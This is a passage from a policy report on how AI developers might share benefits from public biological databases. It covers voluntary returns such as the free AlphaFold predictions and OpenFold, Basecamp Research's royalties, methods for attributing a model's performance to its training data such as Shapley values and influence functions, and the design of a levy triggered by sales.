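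Payments could also add up. If a company with $100 million in revenue trained a model on the whole archive, and each of the four schemes charged 0.1 per cent of revenue, the company would owe $400,000. Of that, $100,000 would go to the high seas scheme, which covers less than 1 per cent of the sequences. The company could owe the same total even if it used only a few treaty-covered records in each category.

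The March draft of the pandemic annex is meant to prevent some of this. Countries would align their own rules with the annex, and companies that complied with a WHO contract would face no further benefit-sharing measures for matters the contract covered. An EU proposal published by the EEAS, the union's diplomatic service, would protect manufacturers from further claims on products covered by their contracts, including claims from national authorities. Neither text would protect an AI developer from claims on other uses of the same model. The annex leaves uses outside its scope to other laws on access and benefit-sharing.

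Sett and colleagues recommend making the schemes' rules as similar as possible. In their simplest option, a single global fund would collect one payment for any use of sequence data and pass the money to all four schemes. The company with $100 million in revenue would then pay $100,000 once, without having to work out which treaty covered each sequence.

Governments would still have to divide the money. If they divided it by number of records, the biodiversity scheme would get about $80,000, the Plant Treaty $14,000, the pandemic system $4,000 and the high seas scheme at most about $1,400. This method is simple, but it would give a genome from a new pandemic virus the same weight as the ten-thousandth sequence from a common soil bacterium. It also wouldn't replace the other benefits the treaties promise, such as timely access to vaccines, which may matter more to a country that shares a dangerous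 virus than its portion of the $4,000.

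## What AI developers give back today

Database licences and treaties require very little of AI developers, so almost everything developers return is voluntary. They give away predictions and models, pay for new data and occasionally give money. Three useful tests of these returns are whether they reach the people who supplied the data, whether the developer would have made them anyway for commercial reasons, and whether the developer can withdraw them. A return that also makes business sense can do a lot of good, but it may stop when those reasons change.

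### AlphaFold's free predictions

Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) launched the AlphaFold Database in 2021. It holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and over three million people in more than 190 countries have used it, according to EMBL, the institute's parent organisation. The partners renewed their agreement in October 2025. They gave no sum or end date in their announcement, so outsiders can't tell how much of the running cost DeepMind pays and how much EMBL-EBI's mostly public funders pay.

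With the renewal, the partners updated the database to match a 2025 release of UniProt and let users download the sequence alignment behind each prediction. Alignments take a lot of computing to produce. DeepMind had not released the ones it used to train AlphaFold 2, and Understanding AI reports that many research groups therefore adapted the finished model instead of training their own.

Other laboratories can now add large sets of AlphaFold 2 predictions to the AlphaFold Database. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* lists more than 17 million proteins from bacteria, over 350,000 from viruses, and a set from the parasites that cause some neglected tropical diseases. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* describes a further release, made with Nvidia and Seoul National University, that shows how proteins fit together. The relevant pages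 credit the laboratories that contribute predictions but give no comparable credit to the scientists whose Protein Data Bank (PDB) structures AlphaFold was trained on.

Many researchers who deposited structures benefit from the prediction tools built on them. A crystallographer, for example, can use a predicted structure as a starting point for solving a new one. The tools do much less for a community that once allowed someone to sample its soil, although better predictions for parasites such as *Leishmania* may eventually help patients in poor countries.

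Commercial motives don't fully explain AlphaFold's free release. Demis Hassabis's decision to make the system widely available reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. Prestige helps a company recruit scientists, but a company that cared only about income might well have charged drug firms for the predictions.

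DeepMind can't take back the AlphaFold predictions people have already downloaded, because the database's CC BY 4.0 licence is irrevocable, but it could stop helping with updates. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team, though the database and the prediction server stayed online. Proteins discovered in the future will be added to the database only if someone continues to fund updates.

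### AlphaFold 3 and what Isomorphic Labs keeps private

DeepMind set much narrower terms for AlphaFold 3, which it announced in May 2024. The model also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs, so it is worth more to a drug company. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, helped develop it and got full access. Everyone else had to use a website with a daily limit.

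More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter criticising the journal *Nature* for publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without enough detail for others to test and use the model. They thought the paper disclosed only enough for an announcement on a company website. DeepMind raised the daily limit on predictions to 20 and promised to release the model's weights for academic use within six months.

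It did release them, but only for non-commercial work and "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion". Users may not fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or distil it (train another model to imitate it). Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against Alphabet's wish to pursue commercial drug discovery through Isomorphic.

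The letter was about scientific standards rather than repaying depositors, but the terms are lopsided. DeepMind can use PDB structures for any purpose, including profit, while a small biotech company that deposited some of them can't use AlphaFold 3 to design a drug. University depositors are better off if DeepMind approves their request. The restrictions also protect Isomorphic's business. DeepMind can close the website or refuse new applicants at any time.

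Isomorphic Labs has not shared its advances beyond AlphaFold 3. In February 2026 it reported that its drug design engine, IsoDDE, more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules. Isomorphic Labs (2026) called the engine proprietary when it announced a $5 billion funding round in November. Its drug candidates had not yet entered clinical trials, so patients have not benefited from them so far.

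The UK Sovereign AI Fund has invested in Isomorphic, so British taxpayers may profit if the company does. But that profit would reward them for the risk they took as shareholders, not for helping to fund the PDB.

### The terms on ESM, Evo and other models

Some developers have been more generous. Meta released ESM-2, a language model for proteins, under a licence that lets anyone use it for profit. The Arc Institute, a non-profit, did the same with its DNA model Evo 2 and also published the training data and code.

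| Model | Developer | Who could get the weights at release | Commercial use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Google DeepMind | Anyone | Barred at first, allowed since 2022 |
| ESM-2 (2022) | Meta | Anyone | Allowed |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | At first nobody, later approved academics | Barred |
| ESM3 (2024) | EvolutionaryScale | Anyone, but only for the smallest version | Barred for that version |
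| Evo 2 (2025) | Arc Institute | Anyone | Allowed |
| OpenFold 3-preview (2025) | OpenFold | Anyone | Allowed |
| IsoDDE (2026) | Isomorphic Labs | Nobody | Through partnerships with Isomorphic |

The ESM models show how quickly terms can change. Former Meta researchers founded the start-up EvolutionaryScale, which released only the smallest version of ESM3, for non-commercial use, and offered the larger versions through a paid service. In late 2025 the team moved again, to Biohub, a non-profit research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. People who had downloaded ESM-2 kept their rights to it, but those rights didn't extend to ESM3.

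Companies seem to be most open with models that their main business doesn't depend on. Meta doesn't sell drugs, so it gave up little by releasing ESM-2, while EvolutionaryScale had nothing to sell but its models. If this pattern holds, companies will tend not to voluntarily release the most profitable models trained on public data.

### OpenFold and its industry members

Restrictions can also lead others to build an open substitute. Mohammed AlQuraishi, now a professor at Columbia University, co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to reproduce the parts of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind hadn't published. His team wrote training code and used four million hours of donated computing time to produce the missing alignments. Meta then used parts of OpenFold's design in its structure predictor, ESMFold.

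Reproducing AlphaFold 3 has been harder. By December 2025 OpenFold had used about $17 million worth of donated computing, much of it to create training data. Drug companies provide computing and money, and in return they vote on research priorities and get new models early. They also test the models on their private data, which academics can rarely obtain, and give feedback.

The companies have a commercial reason to take part, because they don't want to depend on Google for a tool they all need. Understanding AI points out that $17 million split 37 ways, or about $460,000 each, is less than the price of licensing a commercial model. The companies would probably have preferred to keep the model to themselves, but they needed AlQuraishi's team, which wanted it to be open.

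Depositors benefit from this arrangement because any of them, at a university or a company, can run OpenFold's models. The members can stop paying for future versions, but they can't withdraw the ones OpenFold has published. A return can therefore be valuable even when the motive is commercial. In this case, commercial interest led the members to fund a public model that DeepMind had declined to provide.

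### Drug companies' private structures

The same companies share much less of their data. Understanding AI estimates that drug firms have determined hundreds of thousands of protein structures and kept them private, so their collections together may be as large as the PDB. Many of these structures show a protein with a potential drug attached, and the PDB has too few of these.

In 2025 the AI Structural Biology Consortium announced that it would use thousands of private structures to adapt OpenFold 3. Its members include AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Sanofi and Boehringer Ingelheim. In a *Nature* story that Human Progress excerpted, John Karanicolas of AbbVie said that the companies' collections hold exactly what the PDB lacks.

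The companies can do this without showing each other their structures. In federated training, each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the weights. The software company Apheris coordinates the training and combines the changes into one model, so every member gains from the others' experiments.

At the announcement, the consortium had no plans to share the model outside its membership, let alone the structures. Companies have a decent reason to hide a structure while they are working on a drug, because publishing it could reveal their plans to competitors. That reason is much weaker once they have abandoned the project or the drug is on sale.

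The consortium takes a model trained on public structures and improves it for members only. This is legal, but it comes close to the clearest case of free-riding under the fair-play argument.

### New public data, after a year's delay

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta together committed $300 million to Biohub's Virtual Biology Initiative, the largest announced payment by AI developers for open biological data. The initiative will measure how cells respond to drugs and other changes, with the aim of training models to predict those responses.

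Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) puts the collaboration's total at $1.8 billion, of which the three companies are paying a sixth. Biohub pledged $500 million, and the US Department of Energy will spend more than $500 million over five years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is contributing datasets that cost taxpayers more than $500 million in earlier years. The public is therefore supplying over half the total, and roughly half of the public's share had already been spent.

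The companies also get the data they pay for a year before anyone else. "We have to have some incentive for commercial players," Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, said in an interview quoted in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026). According to KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, Rives also said that the government-funded work would carry no such restriction and that the first dataset should be ready in about a year. If the companies paid for that dataset, other scientists may have to wait until late 2028.

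A year's delay is acceptable for data that might not otherwise exist. Late data can still be very useful, as AlphaFold 2's training set showed. The delay matters more to a start-up that competes with Isomorphic.

This is a commercial investment as well as a gift. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said that no single organisation can produce this work today, which gives a company good reason to split the cost. The $300 million pays for new measurements and technologies, not the upkeep of older databases, so the scientists who filled those databases will benefit mainly if they can use the new data or win some of the project's grants. The companies could abandon the project partway through, but once the data are public, they will be as hard to withdraw as the PDB.

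OpenAI's non-profit foundation has started a similar programme, with more than $125 million in grants for biological and medical datasets.

### Basecamp Research's royalties

Basecamp Research, a London start-up founded in 2019, pays the people who supply its data. It collects DNA from soil, water and other samples, trains AI models on the sequences, and designs proteins for clients. In *Collaborate with us under the Nagoya Protocol*, the company offers conservation groups, government agencies and research institutes up-front funding, equipment, training and royalties.

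Basecamp Research (2024) announced that, under its agreement with Cameroon, four communities had agreed to sampling in their areas. The company said it would work with AJESH, a Cameroonian non-profit, to train a local team to extract and process samples. It also promised royalties whenever its AI models used Cameroonian sequences to design proteins for health care or industry. Cameroon's environment ministry said that Indigenous people and local communities had taken part in the negotiations.

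Basecamp has paid at least some royalties. It announced a first round in 2024, to 37 communities and organisations in 13 countries. Goldman (2026), in *Could data from 100 million species help cure disease?*, reports a later company count of 60 organisations in 21 countries since 2023, a year before the first round Basecamp announced. Neither account gives an amount, so it is unclear whether the payments are token or large enough to fund much conservation.

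Many partners may not have received royalties yet. When Basecamp Research (2025) announced new agreements in Malawi and Hungary, it counted more than 125 biodiversity partners, about twice the number of organisations it later reported paying. Some of the others may have joined too recently to earn anything, or may have received training instead.

Of all these returns, Basecamp's royalties go most directly to the people who provided the data. They also suit its business, because the company needs permission to keep sampling and clients may prefer sequences with clear legal rights. Its contracts make the royalties harder to withdraw than a gift, but the payments depend on revenue, and the start-up could go bankrupt. If it did, scientists trained in Cameroon would still have their skills.

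Critics have compared Basecamp's expeditions to a modern form of colonialism that takes value from communities without sharing enough of it. Royalties partly answer this criticism, but it's impossible to judge how well without knowing the amounts. The company is also planning a much bigger collection, covering more than 100 million species from thousands of sites, with Anthropic and Nvidia among its partners. If the collection earned $1 million in royalties for 5,000 sites, each site would get an average of $200.

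Basecamp's model also has a drawback for science, because the company sells access to a database that it describes as larger than any public one. It can charge clients, and pass on part of the money, because they can't download the sequences for free. The model therefore doesn't easily transfer to GenBank or UniProt, which promise open access.

### Money for existing databases

AI developers rarely seem to pay for the upkeep of the databases they train on. The PDB's US data centre got its whole 2023 budget from federal agencies. DeepMind works with EMBL-EBI on the AlphaFold Database, but that database distributes DeepMind's own predictions. The Cali Fund's total of $7,085 is too small to include a full contribution from any large, profitable developer.

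Wikipedia has had more success. Its text is free to copy, but AI companies pay for a faster and more reliable supply through Wikimedia Enterprise. Customers can request the latest version of an article, download a whole language edition that is refreshed hourly, or receive edits as they happen. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers alongside Google. MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* noted that the announcement didn't disclose what they pay.

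Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service, reported revenue of $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million the year before. It had 13 customers on its paid tier, including some on trials or paying in kind. After expenses of $4.4 million, it made a profit of about $3.9 million. Its revenue was slightly more than the Protein Data Bank's US data centre spent in 2023, but only 4 per cent of the foundation's income. The foundation limits the service to 30 per cent of its income to avoid depending on large companies.

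The volunteers who write Wikipedia receive none of this money directly, though it helps maintain the site. The companies are buying a service they need, and they can leave when their contracts end. These payments are closer to a price than to benefit-sharing as defined for scientific data.

AI companies' payments for access to Wikipedia are encouraging for database operators, because they show that these companies will pay for convenient access to material they could copy for free. However, Wikipedia has an advantage over scientific databases, because a chatbot that answers questions about the news needs today's edits, while protein models rarely need data that recent.

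### Is free release already the largest benefit?

Developers can argue that these payments are small compared with the value of a free model. If AlphaFold saved each of the database's three million users one day's work, worth $200, the total would be $600 million, or 80 times the 2023 budget of the PDB's US data centre. Many users probably saved much more than a day. By this estimate, DeepMind did more for science by making AlphaFold free than it would have by paying the centre's entire budget for decades.

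Larger estimates are hard to believe. For example, multiplying 200 million predictions by the PDB's replacement cost of about $100,000 per structure gives $20 trillion, but nobody would have paid to determine most of those structures, and a prediction can't always replace an experiment. EMBL-EBI judged about 80 per cent of the predictions accurate enough to be useful for at least some purposes.

Even on the cautious estimate, AlphaFold 2's free predictions probably did more good than any payment DeepMind could plausibly have owed for using public data. Critics have a better argument about the later models. DeepMind opened AlphaFold 2 to everyone, restricted AlphaFold 3, and left the most commercially valuable successor to Isomorphic, which shares it only with partners. Releasing AlphaFold 2 gave the scientists who deposited the data no claim on these later models, even though AlphaFold 3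 was trained on newer public structures as well as old ones.

Free predictions also don't pay for the databases that make them possible. The AlphaFold Database takes its protein sequences from UniProt, so it depends on the continued work of UniProt's curators. More predictions probably make that work more valuable, but EMBL-EBI and its partners still have to fund the curators' salaries.

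## Whether a database's contribution to a model can be measured

To pay the royalties it has promised, Basecamp Research needs a way to tell which data its models used. Anyone who wants to pay databases in proportion to their contributions also needs to know how much each one added. Researchers call this problem training-data attribution. Their methods can give rough shares for a handful of large databases, but not a reliable value for a single record.

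### Three methods

The simplest method is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one source to see how much worse it gets. Suppose a protein model scores 90 on a 100-point test when trained on both structures and sequences, 40 when trained on structures alone, 10 when trained on sequences alone, and zero when untrained. Leaving out the structures lowers the score by 80 points and leaving out the sequences lowers it by 50, so the two sources get 130 points of credit for a model that scored 90. The total is too high because 40 of the 90 points depend on having both sources, and those points are counted once for each source.

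The Shapley value avoids this double counting. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. It is the average of what a source adds across every possible order of adding the sources one at a time. Structures add 40 points if they come first and 80 if they come second, so they get 60. Sequences add 10 if they come first and 50 if they come second, so they get 30, and the credits now add up to 90.

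For any number of sources, the formula, as Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) give it in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

D is the full set of n sources, S is any group of sources that excludes source i, and V(S) is the score of a model trained on that group. The term in square brackets is the change in score when source i is added to the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the sources in S come before i. In the example, the structures come either first or after the sequences, and each case has a weight of one half.

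*Data Shapley* (2019), an early application of the Shapley value to machine learning, derives the formula from conditions that a fair division should meet, and argues that leave-one-out credit does not meet them. In Xu and colleagues' version of the conditions, the credits must add up to the total, equal contributors must get equal credit, a source that adds nothing must get nothing, and credits for separate tasks must add together.

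Neither method is practical for single records, because the Protein Data Bank (PDB) alone has more than 260,000 of them. Influence functions estimate what would happen if one record were missing, without any retraining. The software works out how a training record pushes the model's weights, and which changes to the weights would make a particular prediction better or worse. A record gets a high score if it pushes the weights in a direction that helps the prediction. In symbols, the influence of record z on prediction z′ is:

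$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

L is the model's error, and ∇L lists how steeply that error changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how those slopes change, which determines how far the weights would move without the record. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended where the error was lowest, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks rarely reach that point.

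### Copies and near-copies

Suppose the developer adds an exact copy of the structures, downloaded from another website. The copy contains no new information, so a model trained on either copy, or on both, gets the same score.

| Source | Leave-one-out, no copy | Shapley, no copy | Leave-one-out, with copy | Shapley, with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structures | 80 | 60 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Copy of the structures | – | – | 0 | 26.7 |
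| Sequences | 50 | 30 | 50 | 36.7 |
| Total | 130 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

Leave-one-out gives each copy of the structures a value of zero, because the developer could delete either one without any loss. In the Shapley calculation, whichever copy comes first gets the credit, so each gets about 26.7 on average. The sequences' value rises to about 36.7 because they are now more likely to come after a copy of the structures, in which case they add 50 points instead of 10.

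Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give results that don't make sense for mirrored databases. GenBank and its European and Japanese partners hold the same sequences, so leave-one-out would assign each archive a value of zero, although losing all three would be a disaster. The Shapley value would assign a website that copied the PDB as much as the PDB itself. With ten identical copies, each would get about 4.4 points.

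Identical copies can be counted as one source, with its credit divided according to who did the work. But retraining can't show how to divide that credit between the depositors, the curators and the organisations that host the files.

Partial overlap between databases is harder to correct for. Removing BFD from AlphaFold 2's searches lowered its score by 0.4 points and removing MGnify lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Leave-one-out would therefore credit the two databases with only 1.1 points between them. Applying the Shapley formula to these figures from Jumper and colleagues, and assuming the other databases are always present, gives about 2.9 points to BFD and 3.2 to MGnify, which add up to the full 6.1.

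Near-identical sequences cause the same problem on a larger scale. Developers often train protein language models on UniRef50, which groups proteins that are at least about half identical and picks one to represent each group. Suppose laboratories in Kenya, Peru and Norway deposit almost the same bacterial protein, and the Norwegian sequence becomes the representative. Removing it would hardly affect the model, because the Kenyan or Peruvian sequence could take its place. Payments based on leave-one-out would therefore go to none of the three laboratories, though paying only the Norwegian one would be arbitrary.

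### Experiments that removed or added data

The most informative retraining experiment on protein structures used OpenFold, the academic reproduction of AlphaFold 2. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) trained the model on random samples from the full training set of roughly 132,000 unique experimental structures. With 10,000 protein chains, or 7.6 per cent of the data, the model scored above 0.81 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 for the full dataset after longer training. With 1,000 chains it scored 0.64, slightly better than the first AlphaFold's median in the 2018 CASP test.

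By this measure, the average structure is worth almost nothing to a developer who already has the others. Most of the value comes from the collection's size and variety, which fits the moral argument that depositors have a stronger claim as a group than as individuals.

The variety of proteins in the training data mattered more than their number. Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole topologies, which are particular arrangements of a protein's parts. On the same test proteins, accuracy was 0.806 with all the available topologies, 0.786 with half of them, 0.678 with a tenth and 0.567 with a twentieth. The model trained on a tenth of the topologies had about 6,400 chains but did worse than one trained on 5,000 random chains. A laboratory that determines the structure of the first protein with a new shape therefore probably contributes far more than one that does so for another version of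 a familiar enzyme.

These were short training runs, and Ahdritz and colleagues warn that models trained so briefly don't learn uncommon structural elements. The accuracy measured in these runs may therefore understate the value of rare structures.

A few structures can also matter a lot for particular predictions. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold 2 has predicted both shapes for some of them. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) tested CFold, a version of the same network trained on fewer structures, and attributed some of these successes to structures in AlphaFold 2's training set. An average over thousands of ordinary proteins would hide a contribution like this.

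A database's value also depends on what the model is for. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. The models trained without them generally did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others. A collection of viral sequences would therefore earn a lot of credit if the models were tested on viral proteins, and almost none if they were tested on plant enzymes.

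The loss also grew with the size of the model, which makes it harder to save money by measuring contributions on a small one. Xu and colleagues propose doing this for text models, using a formula that scales each source's contribution down as the model gets larger, but the contribution of the viral proteins went up. Xu and colleagues tested their method only on a very small scale and acknowledge that the scaling needs more validation.

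Extra data can make a model worse. *GENERator* (2025) compares a genomic model trained mainly on gene regions with one trained on all the available DNA of plants, animals and other complex organisms. The model trained on everything had a lower error during training but did worse on later tasks. Providers of the DNA outside genes would therefore earn credit if the parties measured contribution by training error, but lose credit if they measured it by performance on the later tasks.

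In *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025) report a similar result from adding data to ESM-2, Meta's protein language model. They gave the model extra training on up to 1,000 relatives of each protein in 217 laboratory studies of mutations, and the average correlation between its predictions and the laboratory results fell from 0.439 to 0.398. When they gave the extra training only for proteins that the model had rated as improbable, the correlation rose to 0.462. The same kind of data can thus have positive or negative value, depending on what the model has already learned.

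Database operators would have good reason to argue over the test set. *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust* describes a search for proteins that a new collection, built from 19 billion sequences, might help AlphaFold 2 predict. The researchers sampled 10,000 groups of related proteins, found only 732 with fewer than 30 matches in the existing databases, and chose 473 of these for their experiment. A test on those 473 would probably favour the new collection much more than a test on all 10,000.

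### Scores for individual records

Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether influence functions pick out the right training examples. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If the models no longer got that pattern or fact right, the researchers knew that the removed sentences had mattered. They then looked at the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest.

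For grammar, the share of correct sentences in the top ten reached 86 per cent for phrases such as "there are few", but only 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself", for which an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the share was at most 35 per cent. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top ten sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. These sentences may have helped the model indirectly, so they may not all be mistakes. But Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such scores could lead to unfair compensation. Their experiments took 1,730 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), even though the models were far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

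Proteins may be easier to attribute, because related proteins have similar sequences. Gordon and colleagues calculated influence scores in ESM-2 for four proteins, including green fluorescent protein. They scored 10,000 random proteins from UniRef50 and others that a similarity search had found. A few sequences had far more influence than the rest, and the search had found some of the most influential ones. In further tests, influence fell as sequences became less similar. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* also reports that dissimilar proteins have little effect on the probability a model assigns to a protein.

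A company like Basecamp could therefore pay royalties to whoever supplied the closest relatives of each protein it designs. This would be cheap to run and easy to explain, but it would measure resemblance rather than contribution. If a model designed a protein with no close relatives, nobody would get a royalty, even though the model had learned to design proteins from the whole collection.

Adding up the scores of all of a database's records doesn't give a reliable value for the database either. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes this as the usual approach and notes that it assumes the effects of separate records add together. The overlap between BFD and MGnify shows that this assumption doesn't always hold.

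*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could select whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about their data. A developer would prefer a method that gave a database little credit, while the database's operator would prefer one that gave it a lot.

Occasionally a model's output matches a training record so closely that it can be traced to that record without influence scores. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in the output of the DNA model Evo 2. Of 888 groups of generated sequences, 85 matched a stretch of training data at least 500 letters long, and 22 remained after the team filtered for unique matches. The team was trying to find copies, so copies are probably much rarer in ordinary use.

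### Tracing a contribution to a country or depositor

Even an accurate measure of a sequence's contribution to a model doesn't show which country to pay if nobody recorded where the sample came from. The international nucleotide archives have had a field for this since 1998, but most of their sequences still have no location listed. Raposo and colleagues report that this is improving. Of the 56.9 million sequences deposited in the past five years, 46 per cent include a location, and since March 2023 the archives have required one for new environmental sequences. Raposo and colleagues think it would be neither feasible nor scientifically appropriate to fill in the older records.

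The databases that protein models use most are worse at recording where samples came from. In a 2023 spot check, Raposo and colleagues found no visible location field in 13 of 18 databases that hold non-human data collected in the wild. Those 13 mostly hold proteins, metabolites or biological pathways. A developer who trained on one of them would have to follow links back to the original DNA records, most of which also lack a location. Some sequences have no single origin because many species in many countries share them.

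Depositors are easier to identify, since the nucleotide archives don't accept anonymous submissions. But the depositor may be a German sequencing centre that processed samples for a team in Kenya, so payments to depositors could go to the wrong people.

Processing adds steps between the original data and the result. For instance, data from a seawater sample in the European Nucleotide Archive (ENA) passes through MGnify before reaching the ESM Metagenomic Atlas. MGnify groups similar proteins and provides a representative of each group, which might combine proteins from twenty samples and six countries. ESMFold's predicted structure for the representative also depends on the model's weights, which encode patterns from the PDB and millions of other sequences.

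A company that found a useful enzyme in the atlas might be able to follow the links back to the seawater sample. But those links wouldn't be enough to work out how to divide the credit between that sample, the other nineteen, the crystallographers whose structures helped train ESMFold, and Meta. As *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) points out, records of origin show where data came from, but not how a model would have behaved without that data.

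Raposo and colleagues also find no standard way to pass information about origin along such a chain. If each of four steps kept the correct location for 80 per cent of the records that still had it, about 41 per cent of the original records would have it at the end.

### Models trained on other models' outputs

Predictions can also become training data, as they did for AlphaFold 2. OpenFold's full training set included about 270,000 structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted.

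Removing a database from a model's training data can understate the database's contribution if data derived from it remains. For example, if someone removed the PDB's experimental structures from OpenFold's training data but kept AlphaFold 2's predictions, OpenFold would probably still learn a great deal about protein shapes, because AlphaFold 2 had learned about them from the PDB. A fair test has to remove the predictions too. Ahdritz and colleagues left them out of their experiments with small training sets because the predictions could have leaked information from the full set.

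If a model learns from data produced by other models, a developer can test a database's contribution by retraining the whole series of models without that database. The developer must have recorded which model produced which data, and the test quickly becomes impractical when a model learns from several others that have learned from one another.

### Turning scores into payments

A source's share of a model's accuracy can differ from its share of the model's income. In the example with structures and sequences, suppose customers would pay $90 million for a model that scores 90 but nothing for one that scores below 80. A model trained on either source alone would earn nothing, so the Shapley value would give each source $45 million. Dividing the money in proportion to their contributions to accuracy would give $60 million to the structures and $30 million to the sequences.

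The result also depends on how the parties count the contributors. If a $100 million model would be worthless without either its data or its engineers, the Shapley value gives each $50 million. If structures and sequences count as two sources, and both are essential, the three contributors get a third each. The data's share rises from a half to two-thirds, although the model hasn't changed. The parties would therefore have to agree on a list of contributors, a test and a way of converting accuracy into money before anyone trained a model.

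The calculation itself is feasible when there are only a few sources. Five databases can form 31 training sets. A full OpenFold training run takes about 50,000 GPU-hours, so 31 full runs would take about 1.55 million. But OpenFold reached roughly 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours, and 31 runs of that length would take 46,500, slightly less than one full run. The short runs would miss some of what models learn later, but they could show whether protein structures contributed closer to a third or two-thirds of the accuracy.

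Twenty databases can form more than a million training sets. Because exact Shapley values often take exponential time to calculate, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) developed faster approximations in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Xu and colleagues used 64 random orderings of the sources instead of every possible ordering. Grouping the data may also help. In tests on models for tabular data, *From Behavior to Provenance* found that rankings of groups of training data were slightly more stable than rankings of individual training tasks.

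Running the experiments also requires access to the model's code and training data. Outsiders can retrain OpenFold because both are public, but only Isomorphic Labs could retrain IsoDDE. A database operator could use an open model as a stand-in, though Isomorphic could reasonably object that its own model learned from different data.

Rough shares would be enough to divide a fund between the PDB, UniProt and MGnify, but not to set payments for individual records. If developers divided $10 million equally among the 132,000 experimental structures in OpenFold's training set, depositors would receive about $76 per structure. The same sum divided among the 307 million sequences in the nucleotide archives would come to about 3 cents each, less than the cost of sending it. Unequal payments would require reliable scores for individual records, which influence functions can't yet provide. A levy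 on company revenue would avoid the measurement problem, but governments or developers would have to choose the rate and the recipients on other grounds.

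## Design choices for a workable obligation

Anyone designing a benefit-sharing levy has to decide when a company owes money, how to calculate the amount, who receives it, and what incentive to give the company to pay.

### When a duty would begin, and who would pay

A duty to share benefits could begin when a developer trains a model on a database, since that is when the developer uses the data. This would cover companies that keep their models secret. But a start-up whose model failed would owe as much as one whose model succeeded, and a university would owe something unless the rules exempted it. Outsiders also often can't tell whether a company has trained a model.

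Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) nevertheless ties payment to training. The European think tank wants AI developers to pay creators collectively, under EU copyright law and market-access law (the rules a product must meet to be sold in the EU). It argues that individual licences leave out most of the material models learn from, because the largest developers make deals only with the largest rights holders. Market-access rules could reduce secrecy about training, since a developer might have to account for its training before selling its product. But the proposal concerns copyrighted work, so protein structures under CC0 would need a separate rule.

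A payment due on release would be easier to enforce, because releases are public. But it would penalize developers for sharing their models. The Arc Institute would owe a payment for publishing its DNA model Evo 2, while Isomorphic Labs would owe nothing for IsoDDE, which it keeps private.

If the duty begins with sales, companies pay only once they have income, and free models stay free. A start-up that adapts someone else's weights would owe a share of what it earns with them. A company that uses its model only in-house would owe nothing until it sold a product, and a drug firm might design candidates for ten years before selling a drug. The rules could narrow that gap by counting partners' payments for drug candidates as sales. With that addition, sale looks like the best of the three triggers.

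An obligation triggered by sales can make several companies pay for the same use of data. The law firm Covington gives the example of a food brand that buys a plant extract from a supplier. The supplier used sequence data to develop the extract, but the brand has never looked at a sequence. Value-added tax solves a similar problem by letting each company deduct what its suppliers have paid. Suppose a developer sells $1 million of protein designs to an enzyme maker, which sells $10 million of enzymes. At a rate of 1 per cent of sales, the developer pays $10,000. The enzyme maker owes $100,000, deducts the developer's $10,000 and pays $90,000. The total is $100,000, however many companies handle the designs on the way.

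### The base and the rate

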